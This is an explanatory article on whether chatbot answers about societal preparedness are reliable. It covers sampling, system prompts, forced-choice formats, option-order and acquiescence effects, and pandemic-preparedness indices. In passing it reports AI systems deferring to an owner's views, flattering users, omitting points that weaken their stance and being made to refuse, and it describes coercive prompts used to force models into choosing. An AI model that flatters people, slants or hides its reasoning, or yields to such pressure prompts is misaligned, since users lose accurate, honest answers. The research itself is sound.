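# Reliability of language models' answers on whether society is prepared

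## What happens when a language model is asked whether society is prepared

A language model is a computer program that takes text and produces a likely continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation. They answer nearly any question, so people ask them ones that nobody can yet settle, such as whether AI endangers humanity, whether governments could cope with another pandemic, or whether an economy could absorb mass job loss. People then repeat the replies as what "AI thinks". Deciding how far to trust such a reply is mostly a measurement problem, one that survey researchers have long had with human respondents.

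In a fairly typical example, Mala Bhargava, who explains technology to lay readers, asked six chatbots "Does AI pose a threat to humans?" for an October 2026 column in the Indian newspaper Mint. She reported that all six gave "a confident YES", but the replies she describes varied more than that. Perplexity's began "Yes, but…" and Claude's "Yes, in some ways", while ChatGPT's opened with how much the threats vary. Grok's, which she found the most useful, covered threats from unemployment to autonomous weapons and described their severity, timing and probability as highly uncertain. The six-out-of-six result therefore partly reflects how Bhargava classified the replies. A yes to this question also conveys little, since "yes, in some ways" would be a correct answer about cars or dogs too.

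She then tried America.gov, the US government's chatbot, which President Trump had launched on September 29. It declined to give "a personal or political judgement" and changed her term "AI" to "Super Intelligence". When she tried again, it refused in slightly different words. Financial Express' *What is America.gov?* (2026) reports that on launch day Trump signed an order pushing executive departments to replace the first term with the second. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) cites an official who said the site runs on Grok and Gemini, both of which had answered yes on Bhargava's devices. The versions may differ, so the comparison is not controlled, but it casts doubt on treating one product's answer as Gemini's answer in general.

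Journalists ask such questions because they can write a story about the replies. According to sofokleous10.gr's *How could Artificial Intelligence wipe out humanity?* (2026), Business Insider asked four chatbots the same question about human extinction and had them rank the scenarios by likelihood. Survey researchers want answers they can compare with human polls. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models a question that AI researchers had already answered. Developers look for faults in their own models, and Anthropic tested its Claude Sonnet 5 model on prompts about "bias and integrity".

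Advocates question a model so that they can use its answer as testimony. Senator Bernie Sanders filmed himself questioning Claude about data collection and privacy, and indy100's *Bernie Sanders’ conversation with AI chatbot Claude gets the meme treatment* quotes him as writing that the chatbot's warnings were "shocking and should wake us up". The Daily Dot's *Bernie Sanders gets Claude to repeat concerns on AI* collected jokes along with critics' complaints that chatbots tell people what they want to hear. Of these people who ask, the advocate relies most on the reply, because the video only works if viewers accept it as testimony.

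### From the question to a letter

Take a narrower question of the same family:

*Is society prepared for advanced AI? (A) Yes (B) No*

This is a forced-choice question, meaning the respondent must pick one of the listed options. Survey researchers call the wording together with its options an item. Suppose a chatbot answers "(B) No". Several steps led to that answer, and each could have led to a different one.

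The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the whole sequence it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and it turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the "temperature", a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. In an invented example, at T = 1 the token "B" gets a probability of 0.70, "A" gets 0.20, and all other tokens, including the "It" of "It depends", share the remaining 0.10. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. Twenty new conversations would produce about fourteen Bs, four As and two other replies, but a columnist who asks once sees only one draw. At T = 0.5 the odds of B over A rise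 from 3.5:1 to 12.25:1, and near zero the program picks B almost every time, so a model can look firm because someone lowered the temperature, even though the scores haven't changed.

The scores come from training. In the first and longest phase, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. A model fresh from this phase might well follow the item with another quiz question. *Look at the Text*, a 2024 paper on multiple-choice tests, describes early models such as GPT-3 as so poor at following instructions that nobody could interpret what they wrote, and gives this as one reason why researchers used to rank the probabilities of the options and ignore the written reply. Post-training, the phase after next-token prediction, made models better at following instructions. It also gives a model its assistant manner, its rules and its stated positions, largely by rewarding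 some replies over others. The 0.70 on "B" therefore reflects both what people have written about society and AI and what the developer rewarded, but the letter does not show how much each contributed.

A system prompt is a text of instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the user's words, and users usually don't see it. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that Claude's web and mobile apps begin every conversation with one, but that programmers who call the model directly through its API do not get it. A journalist using the app and a researcher using the API can therefore ask the same question but send the model different text. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, for example, lets the model decline to give a bare yes or no on contested issues. Kauk used no system prompt.

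The programmer Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, concluded that Anthropic leaves crucial portions out of the system prompts it publishes, though part of his evidence is the model's own account of its instructions. The prompt he examined, for Claude Fable 5.1, also tells the model that its reliable knowledge ends in June 2026. Unless the model searches the web, its answer on whether society is prepared describes society as of that date, which few people who ask check.

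Operators can change this layer overnight. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that America.gov at first confirmed that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, then began refusing the question while Trump was still speaking at the launch. According to The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies*, a policy analyst asked whether Trump's budget law had made the poorest poorer and the richest richer, "One word answer only please", and got "Yes" one day and a refusal the next. Outsiders can't confirm the reprogramming that headline claims. NDTV's *US Government's New AI Chatbot Pulls Back From Debunking Trump*, an agency report, says it is unclear whether the administration had changed the settings, and a new prompt, a new filter and a new model look the same from outside. The evidence is better for Grok,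 whose political answers changed with edits to its system prompt in a New York Times test summarised by The Decoder. A business version without those edits gave more neutral answers.

Many models can also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The letter then depends on the reasoning, and the program samples the reasoning too. If r stands for one possible chain of reasoning, then

P(B | question) = Σ_r P(r | question) × P(B | question, r)

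so an early turn in the reasoning can settle the outcome. In July 2025 Grok's developer, xAI, described an odd instance, which Willison (2025) reproduces. Asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or its owner Elon Musk had said on the subject. Usually the effect is duller. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had six models fill in questionnaires as stand-ins for human respondents, at minimal and at high reasoning effort. The answers of GPT-5.4 shifted by 0.37 and those of Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.31 on a standardised scale on which mere repetition produces about 0.09. The other four moved by less than 0.2, one of them within the noise.

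Last, the researcher has to turn the reply into a letter. One method is to read the text and code it, as Bhargava did by eye when he counted "Yes, in some ways" as a yes. The other is to compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token, without reading the text. This takes little compute, but it can give badly wrong results with today's chat models. For example, a model about to refuse might put 0.90 on "I" (as in "I can't judge that"), 0.06 on "B" and 0.02 on "A". The comparison would record a "No", although the model would have given no answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two methods and found that first-token readings heavily misrepresent what such models write. It warns most strongly about sensitive topics, where refusals are likely.

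Even a correctly recorded letter leaves out information, because forced binary choice combines strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty into one outcome (*Mind the Gap*, 2026). An undecided model and a model with a settled answer can therefore both be recorded as "B". *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that the format also changes the answers themselves, though researchers dispute in which direction, according to the short review in *GYROval* (2026).

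### Three readings of the reply

Even if all of that goes well and the record shows "(B) No", a reader can interpret the answer in three ways, each requiring a different check.

On the *world reading*, the reply that society is not prepared is taken as a statement of fact, like one from a reference work or an expert. To check it, someone has to define in advance what would count as prepared, wait for the event or stage a test, and compare the outcome with the reply. One event can check only one answer, and a model with no insight will be right about half the time on yes/no questions if the true answers split evenly. Trust would therefore have to come from a record over many questions. For advanced AI, the outcome may come too late to help anyone who wanted advice.

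On the *attitude reading*, the reply is a self-report, a statement by the model about its own views, behaviour, knowledge or confidence. Sanders's video invites this reading, as does any headline containing "AI thinks". The way to check such a reply is to look at the model's behaviour in other tasks, rather than at the state of society. A model that in some sense believes society is unprepared should also show this when a user asks it to draft a city's emergency budget or assess a company's plans, without asking a survey question.

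Language models may have preferences that can be measured. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out their choices. They found stable dispositions, such as picking shorter tasks when the work was tedious, and these were more coherent in more capable models. However, preferences among tasks are very different from views on public policy, and questionnaires seem to be a poor way to measure either. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' ratings of statements about themselves with their choices in concrete situations. The relation was inconsistent, and for several traits higher self-ratings went with less of the behaviour.

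A cruder warning comes from a September 2026 exchange printed in Nautilus' *What Grok and Claude Have to Say about the AI Apocalypse*. A user asked Grok whether AIs were going to kill everyone, and its reply began "No." The user then told it to play devil's advocate against its own response and be "super harsh", and Grok wrote "AIs will wipe you out. Deliberately." Because the user had requested the second reply, anyone who treats it as a confession needs to explain why the first was not sincere.

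On the *competence reading*, the reply indicates how much the model knows or how sure it is. Bhargava's "confident YES" is closer to this reading. It can be checked by measuring the model's accuracy on questions with known answers. If a model is right on eight in ten of the questions where it claims 80% confidence, its stated confidence is informative. Kauk cites earlier work in which models could, to some degree, predict which questions they would answer correctly. But the preparedness question has no known answer, so anyone who relies on such a record must assume that it carries over from questions that do. The 0.70 from the invented example doesn't help either, because it is the probability that the next token is "B", not the probability that society is unprepared.

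People switch between these readings without noticing. Bhargava wanted to know what the chatbots "thought" of the threat, was struck by how confident their answers sounded, and concluded that it was time to go back to worrying. That conclusion depends on reading the chatbots' answers as evidence about the world, but nothing in her test shows whether they are.

### Reliability and validity

In psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits, reliability is how consistently repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is said to measure.

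A model that answers "No" every time it is asked whether society is prepared, on any device and any day, is perfectly reliable on that question. The answer may be true, but the model would have given it in a well-prepared society too, so its consistency is not evidence of validity. Kauk distinguishes reliability from validity in his study, where he calls the measurement reliable but also writes that "model outputs are not beliefs".

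If a model is asked the same question repeatedly in one afternoon and answers A half the time and B the other half, a single reply is weak evidence about society, which did not change that afternoon. Averaging over many runs reduces this noise, which is why Kauk ran every query five times. It does not remove a bias that all the runs share, whether that bias comes from the training text, the developer's rewards or the system prompt.

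The validity of an answer also depends on what readers take it to measure. The same "(B) No" might be an excellent measure of what post-training rewarded but a worthless measure of whether society is prepared. Someone has to define what a prepared society would look like before anyone can test the answer as a measure of preparedness.

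## What "prepared" means and why people disagree about it

Preparedness is the capacity of a society or government to prevent, absorb or recover from a stated event, judged against a stated standard. The item "Is society prepared for advanced AI?" specifies neither the event nor the standard. It also leaves open which society is meant, by what date it must be prepared, and how much the preparations may cost. Anyone who answers has to fill these gaps, and a model in effect does the same, but a bare "(B) No" doesn't show how they were filled.

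Whether society is prepared for advanced AI can depend on details the question leaves out. "Advanced AI" might mean automated attacks on hospital computers, the loss of most office jobs within three years, or a system that its developer can't control. A government that could manage the attacks may have no plan for the other two. "Society" might mean one city or the whole world. A country can be ready for the AI of 2026 but not the AI of 2030. The answer can also depend on cost, which is easy to forget. Almost any rich country could prepare for mass unemployment by guaranteeing every worker's wage for two years, but few voters would accept the taxes, so "not prepared" can just mean that a country decided not to buy more protection.

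With the gaps filled, the claim that a society is prepared can be written as

P(loss from E ≤ k | what S has in place at time t) ≥ q

where E is the event, S the society, t the date, k the largest loss one would tolerate, and q how sure one wants to be of staying below it. The probability on the left is a matter of fact, although it may be very hard to estimate. It depends on things that people can look up, such as laws, stocks, staff and plans. The limits k and q are value judgements, as is the amount worth spending to meet them.

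### One list of facts, two verdicts

Take an invented country with the following AI policy:

- Developers must report serious AI incidents to a regulator within 72 hours.
- The regulator has 60 technical staff. It can fine companies, but it needs a court order to take a model offline, which takes about ten days.
- Last spring, ministries rehearsed their response to an AI-assisted attack on the power grid.
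- The unemployment office has a written plan for mass layoffs and can process 200,000 new claims a month.

One auditor reports that a country is prepared because it has a law, a staffed regulator and written or rehearsed plans for the main risks. A second auditor reports that the same country is unprepared because it fails both of his tests. The regulator could not take a dangerous model offline within a day, since the court order alone takes ten days. The unemployment office could not send a first payment within a month to each of a million people who lost their jobs over one quarter. It could process only 600,000 claims in that quarter, and the last of the remaining 400,000 people would wait about two more months.

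The auditors agree on every fact, so no further research into the country's policies would settle their dispute. They would have to argue about what a government owes its citizens.

They also share the assumption, which may be false, that the items on the list would reduce the damage if something went wrong. Researchers have been able to test this assumption for pandemics.

### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

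In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, published the Global Health Security (GHS) Index with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index used 140 questions to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while the average was 40.2. The GHS Index concluded that no country was fully prepared, but it also labelled every country with at least 66.7 points "most prepared". A reader could therefore cite it to say that the United States was prepared or that it was not.

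Chinese authorities reported the first cluster of what became COVID-19 about two months later. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, by combining their ranks on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the index, came first, while the United States came 32nd and the United Kingdom 35th. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 a perfect reversal, so countries with better index ranks tended to do worse. However, the performance ranking is crude. Its data give New Zealand a recovery rate of 124% and the United Kingdom one of 0.45%, which must come from how the countries kept records.

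Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, used regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Exposure to infected air travellers from China explained much of the variation in how soon countries found their first case, and the index added almost nothing. The index was also not a significant predictor of deaths per million up to 1 July 2020, while each additional percentage point of people aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10% higher. By 19 October, the correlation between index score and deaths per million was 0.35, according to Baum (2021) in *Explaining covid-19 performance*, so countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) reports that most published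 attempts to test the index found that it failed.

These early comparisons have two serious problems. First, they make a country that tests few people and registers few deaths look successful. Second, COVID-19 killed mainly old people, and the rich countries that score well on the index tend to have old populations.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both in 183 countries. In place of reported COVID-19 deaths they used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, for 2020 and 2021. They then divided each country's figure by the number of deaths it would have had if people of each age had died at the American rate:

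CMR = excess deaths / Σ_i (u_i × p_i)

CMR stands for comparative mortality ratio, u_i is the American COVID-19 death rate at age i, and p_i is the number of people of that age in the country. Suppose, with invented rates, that the disease kills 1 in 1,000 people under 65 and 20 in 1,000 people 65 or older. Expected deaths would be 29,000 in a country with 9 million younger and 1 million older people, and 67,000 in a country with 7 million younger and 3 million older people. If each country had 40,000 excess deaths, their crude death rates would be equal, but the CMR would be 1.38 in the younger country and 0.60 in the older one.

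Before the age correction, the correlation between the index and excess mortality was 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size. After the correction, it was −0.39, meaning that higher scores went with lower excess mortality. With income held constant, a score five points higher went with a CMR 0.21 lower; the world average CMR was 1.79.

This is the best evidence in the index's favour, but it depends on which estimates of excess deaths are used. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) and from The Economist, the link disappeared. The estimates differ most for countries with the poorest records. The main analysis used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, which are generally two to three times the WHO's for countries that score below 40. The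 researchers argue that the other two sets rely too heavily on reported deaths, and they cite a Zambian post-mortem study that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. They may be right, but three of them worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index, and a result that depends on modelled deaths in countries without good records needs confirmation by others.

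A follow-up, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, 2024), shows the effect of each correction separately. With income held constant, a 10% higher index score went with 3% more reported deaths in the first 300 days of a country's epidemic. After correcting for under-reporting, it went with 7% fewer deaths. After correcting for age as well, it went with 10% fewer, with an uncertainty range that extends to no effect. Age mattered less here than in the 2023 paper, perhaps because rich countries have older populations and the calculation already allowed for income. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (Madden, 2026) likewise found that adjusting for age hardly changed the ranking of selected countries on excess deaths.

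Not everyone who made these corrections found a link. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) studied 177 countries up to September 2021, using estimates from the same institute that Ledesma and colleagues relied on. They analysed the infection rate and the share of infected people who died separately, and adjusted for age, income, body weight and other factors. None of the preparedness indices they tried, including the GHS Index, was meaningfully associated with either outcome. Higher trust was associated with fewer infections. A comparison between countries can't establish that this relation is causal, but if it is, raising trust between people in every country to at least Denmark's level might have cut infections worldwide by 40%.

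The newest test, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), compared 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Across all the countries, higher index scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the link was weaker and in most years not statistically significant. A modest effect is easy to miss in such small groups, but the result fits the suspicion that the index partly measures how rich a country is.

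Whether countries rated as better prepared had lower death rates also depended on the date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with death rates in the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates. There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55.

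The index probably contains some information about which countries would lose fewer people, but less than its makers have claimed. On the GHS Index website, they summarised the 2023 study as finding that the "vast majority" of countries with strong capacity had lower mortality. A correlation of −0.39 means the index accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. The United States, which still ranked first in the 2021 edition, had the 41st-lowest CMR among 57 high-income countries.

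Any link between the index and mortality seems to come mostly from the general quality of government. In Ledesma and colleagues' tables, government effectiveness has a correlation of −0.60 with CMR, compared with only −0.12 for rehearsing response plans and −0.03 for emergency response operations. Baum suggests this is because the index measured capacity but not the willingness to use it. The United States scored high for training epidemiologists, but political intervention then kept its disease-control agency from applying their science. Ledesma and colleagues write that the index was meant as "an inventory of the resources and plans available within each nation" and not as a predictive model.

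Baum also credits the 2019 report with being right that the world as a whole was not well prepared, although it was wrong about individual countries. An answer to "Is society prepared?" can likewise be right about the world as a whole but of little use to a government that wants to know what to fix.

### How AI readiness is scored

The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers digital infrastructure, human capital and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. It mainly measures whether an economy can adopt AI and profit from it. It also includes some protection against job loss, such as the share of the population covered by social safety nets. But coverage doesn't measure how many people a safety net can serve under strain, so the unemployment office in the invented country might cover every worker and still leave 400,000 of them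 waiting.

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. The 2025 edition has 69 indicators under six headings, one of which is resilience. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, earlier editions measured how prepared a government was to deploy AI in public services, while the new one measures how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". A government's rank could therefore change partly because the definition of readiness changed. Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank, reports that the index defines policy capacity, another of the headings, as the extent to which a government can design and carry out effective AI policies in line with a clear national vision. A country whose vision is to adopt AI as fast as possible could in principle score well on that heading without planning for any failure.

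The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, uses its AI Safety Index to grade companies on matters such as how they assess risks and what they disclose. The index does not cover governments, hospitals, schools and everyone else who would have to cope if a company's precautions failed. Society could therefore be unprepared even if every company got good grades, or well defended despite having some careless companies.

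A commentator can accurately cite the IMF or Oxford Insights to call a country prepared, or cite poor company grades to call it unprepared. No event has yet tested the AI indices as COVID-19 tested the GHS Index. All three consist largely of the kind of evidence that did poorly in that test, namely policies and capacities that someone can check before anything has gone wrong.

### "Nobody is prepared" and "we will adapt"

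People who think that society is unprepared usually point to the speed of change. Stanford University's *What should governments do about AI and jobs?* (2026) describes a March 2026 panel at which Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, said that change was coming "far faster than our politics realizes". Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, recalled the three or four million Americans who lost manufacturing jobs in the 1990s and 2000s, and said the country was still suffering the consequences. She said of a further shock from AI, "I don't know how we can handle it, truthfully." Other participants worried that official statistics would arrive too late for governments to act on them. Sunak and Raimondo both went on to recommend better retraining, which suggests they did not think the problem hopeless.

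Their opponents answer that societies have rarely been ready for a new technology in advance and have mostly coped. The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer puts this view strongly in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), a canvassing of experts by Elon University. For people who believe in innovation and in humanity's ability to respond to it, he writes, "this will be our finest moment", because humans have "remarkable coping capabilities". On this view, the lack of a plan is weak evidence that a society is unprepared, because preparedness depends on the ability to improvise.

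Of the 386 experts in that canvassing, 45% expected people to be only "a little" or "not at all" resilient once AI plays a much larger role, and about half expected them to be somewhat to very resilient. Anderson and Rainie invited more than 4,000 people and call the result non-scientific, so the percentages describe only those who chose to reply. The question was also about people's resilience, not about governments. Many respondents added that most people will accept AI's influence passively and so feel no need to be resilient, which makes it unclear what a low rating meant.

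The two camps disagree mainly about whether institutions can react faster than the harm arrives, and whether a society can recover from the harm done in the meantime. Goldschmidt's reversal gives the optimists some support because it is consistent with well-resourced European countries starting badly and then catching up. It also supports the pessimists, since catching up did not help the people who had already died. If jobs disappear gradually, late adaptation could still help most of those affected. Nobody could adapt after human extinction, the extreme case, to which some AI researchers give a substantial probability.

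One proposal from the Stanford event falls between the camps. Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, argued that governments should work out in advance what they would do if, say, unemployment rose sharply and the share of income going to workers fell. Governments would need to write rules for such events, but they would not need to predict which ones will happen.

### Five questions that can be settled

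A resolvable question is one whose answer will be settled by a stated observation at a stated time. The running example could be broken up in many ways. One of them is this:

1. On 31 December 2027, will a US federal statute be in force that expressly lets a named agency order a developer to withdraw an AI model from public use?
2. Will the British government publish, before the end of 2027, a report on a national exercise that simulates an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid?
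3. In an unannounced test during 2027, will regulators in at least 20 of the 27 EU member states respond within 24 hours to a simulated report of a serious AI failure?
4. If the US unemployment rate rises by at least two percentage points within any twelve months before 2030, will at least 80% of eligible new claimants receive a first payment within 21 days in the following quarter?
5. Will an official inquiry, published by the end of 2030, find that an AI system was the main cause of a power cut that began after 1 January 2027 and left a million people in one country without electricity for more than 72 hours?

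Anyone can check a model's answers to these. The first two cover inventory, like much of the GHS Index, and a country could pass both and still fail in a crisis. The third comes closer to measuring performance, but somebody has to organise the test. The fourth measures performance under real strain, but it can't be resolved unless unemployment rises that fast. The fifth measures an outcome that depends on luck as well as preparation, since there may be no such power cut just because nobody attacked the grid.

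The five questions leave out much of what people mean by the original question. They cover a few places and a few dangers that someone has already thought of, whereas many people who worry about advanced AI are worried about systems unlike any that exist. The questions also still involve value judgements, such as the choice of 20 states, 80% of claimants and 72 hours, which readers are less likely to notice than those in the word "prepared". To reach an overall verdict, somebody still has to decide how far a fast benefits office makes up for a missing law, and the two auditors would probably disagree about that too.

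## How a forced choice shapes the answer

People who poll language models rarely break a question up like that. They ask the short version and list some options, and the options affect the answer. The running example could take at least four formats:

- *Yes/no:* "Is society prepared for advanced AI? (A) Yes (B) No"
- *Agreement scale:* "Society is prepared for advanced AI", with options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree"
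- *Paired comparison:* "Is society better prepared for (A) advanced AI or (B) another pandemic?"
- *Numeric range:* "How likely is society to cope with advanced AI? (A) under 10% (B) 10–25%", and so on up to 100%

A yes/no question records a 40% chance of coping and a 2% chance as the same "No". Numeric ranges separate the two, but someone has to choose where each range begins and ends. A paired comparison always picks one event as the one society is better prepared for, even if society is badly unprepared for both.

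Chat models often answer such items with an essay, so researchers can force a choice in three ways. They can add an instruction, such as "answer with one letter only". They can block every token that doesn't belong to a listed option. Or they can ignore the reply and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters.

Instructing a model to choose can turn a non-answer into an opinion. Röttger and colleagues gave ten models, the newest from late 2023, the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. Without an instruction to choose, four of the models never picked an option, and even the most compliant model failed to pick one for about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 such replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 argued both sides. The researchers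 then tried increasingly forceful instructions, the last of which claimed that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Under these instructions, GPT-3.5 picked an option at least four times in five, while GPT-4 still almost never did. When the researchers removed the options and let models write freely, the positions changed again.

The method used to force a choice also affects the answer. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods by having ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, predict how particular Americans and Germans had answered political surveys. The researchers also reversed the options, or replaced their text with letters, and measured how far the answers still agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 when the researchers read the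 probabilities of the first token, 0.74 when they fixed the output format, and 0.76 when the model answered freely and then classified its own text. The study judged methods mainly by how well they reproduced human answers, so it doesn't show which one best captures a model's own view, but a method whose results depend on the order or labels of the options is a poor way to measure anyone's view.

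### Five polls on one website

Opper, an AI company, hosts AI Roundtable, where several models vote on a question and explain their votes. Judging by the wording, users seem to write the questions and options. The polls are undated and their panels differ, so they are not a controlled experiment, but they show how much a headline can depend on the options.

All four models voted "No" in Opper's *Will ai kill humanity?* and "Yes" in Opper's *Will AGI pose a serious threat to humanity*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.) Anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should agree with both verdicts, and several replies made this point. GPT-5.4 voted "No" because "will kill humanity" was "too certain a claim", while GPT-5.5 voted "Yes" because even a low-to-moderate probability of severe harm counts as a serious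 threat. Opper's summary of the "Yes" vote describes the threat the models agreed on as "existential", a word the question did not use.

The explanations are harder to reconcile than the votes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only model on both panels, defended its "No" by writing that AI "does not naturally develop a desire for self-preservation". It defended its "Yes" by writing that an AGI might pursue self-preservation as a step towards other goals. Both can be true, since the first is about an innate drive and the second is about a strategy. But each reply left out the point that would have weakened its vote, so a reader who saw only one would get a one-sided picture of what the model writes about AI risk.

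Whether a poll let models decline to make a prediction seems to have mattered even more. Opper's *What is the probability that AGI will become the successor* asked how likely AGI was to replace humanity or hasten its destruction, and offered four outcomes plus a fifth option, "It's impossible to make a reasonable prediction". All six models chose the fifth. Opper's *What is your p(doom)* asked for the probability that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction or permanent loss of control, and offered eight numeric ranges with no option to decline. Three of the five models chose 26–50% and two chose 1–10%.

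Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5 took part in both polls. All four called prediction impossible in the poll that offered that option and gave a range in the one that didn't. The missing option is the most likely explanation, although the questions also differ somewhat and nobody checked whether the models would repeat their votes. A journalist could have used either poll to report what these models "think" about the end of humanity.

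In the p(doom) poll, GPT-5 wrote "I vote E (26-50%)", although that range is fourth in the published list. Either the model received a different list or it mislabelled its choice. A program that matched the letter to the published order would have recorded its answer as 51–75%.

Opper's *When strong Artificial General Intelligence first fully arrives* asked six models about the 25 years after AGI appears. The options were labeled "Outcome 1" to "Outcome 6", and the models had to fill in what each one meant. All six ended up voting for "Outcome 3". Five of them had apparently used the third slot for a turbulent, unequal transformation. Gemini 3.1 Pro first voted for abundance under "Outcome 1", but switched after it received the others' arguments. The tally can't be interpreted without the text the models wrote, and the agreement on the number 3 may only show that they list scenarios in a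 similar order.

### Order and labels

An option-order effect is a change in the answer caused only by the position of the options. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reported a strong one in 2023. According to the review in *GYROval*, they found that 43 models favoured the letter A even when the options were in random order. After they corrected for order and labels, the answers were close to random. This is worse than an ordinary bias because it suggests that there was hardly any opinion to recover. The finding applies to models from 2023, though.

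Models can favour an answer because of its letter or its position in the list. *GYROval* describes a 2024 experiment by Zheng and colleagues that tried to separate the two effects. Attaching the letters to different positions changed little, but removing them made GPT-3.5's choices far more even, so most of the bias came from the letters. Changing "(A) Yes (B) No" to "(A) No (B) Yes" changes each answer's letter and position together, so it can't show which one matters, but averaging over both versions offsets either bias.

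The order of the options now has little effect on the best models' answers when a question has a right answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options in the American law-school admission test. Frontier models changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of their answers, while small models changed 25–30%, with no consistent bias towards any position.

On questions without a right answer, order can still change individual choices. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a model compare pairs of items in two replications of political science studies, with each pair shown in both orders. About 9% of the choices flipped when the order was reversed, compared with 1.4% when the researchers repeated an identical request. The model chose the second item slightly more often in one replication and showed almost no order preference in the other. The overall scores from the two orders still correlated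 at 0.98, because each score combined many comparisons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also found a real but small effect. In 29,580 answers about escalating a crisis, Claude chose the first of five options 22.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if order had no effect.

Recent models' answers on agreement scales seem fairly robust to the order of the options. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) asked 17 models how far they agreed with statements from 15 questionnaires about authoritarian attitudes, then asked again with the options reversed. When models had to pick an option, their scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93, so the ranking of the models hardly changed. When they wrote out their reasoning and three other models rated the text, the correlation was 0.73. Rating errors may explain part of the difference, since the three raters together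 caught only 38% of the authoritarian answers that people identified. Reversing the options barely changed the average score in either format.

These averages are reassuring for someone who asks hundreds of questions, but less so for someone who asks only whether society is prepared, because a single answer has no others to balance it out. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) summarises tests of how many individual answers stayed the same when the options were reversed. Only 69% of answers did for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and 8% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. All three models are now old, and current ones may do better. A pollster can check by asking the question again with the options reversed.

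### Agreement and wording

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which survey researchers have long known in people. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for it by varying the wording of questions about legal texts. A neutral version might ask whether a clause was "valid" or "void", while others asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards answering "no", whether that means agreeing or disagreeing with the statement.

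His own counts don't really support this. He compares the "no" answers in the "disagree" version with the "void" answers in the neutral one, although "no, I don't disagree" means the clause is valid. It makes more sense to compare the "agree" and "disagree" versions with each other, since a consistent model's "yes" rates should add up to 100%. GPT-4o answered yes to 42% of the "agree" questions and 57% of the "disagree" questions, a total of 99%. Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to 38% and 92%, so it answered yes to both versions for at least 30% of the texts. The other three models' rates add up to between 120% and 128%. Totals this far above 100% look like acquiescence, although the double negative may simply have caused errors.

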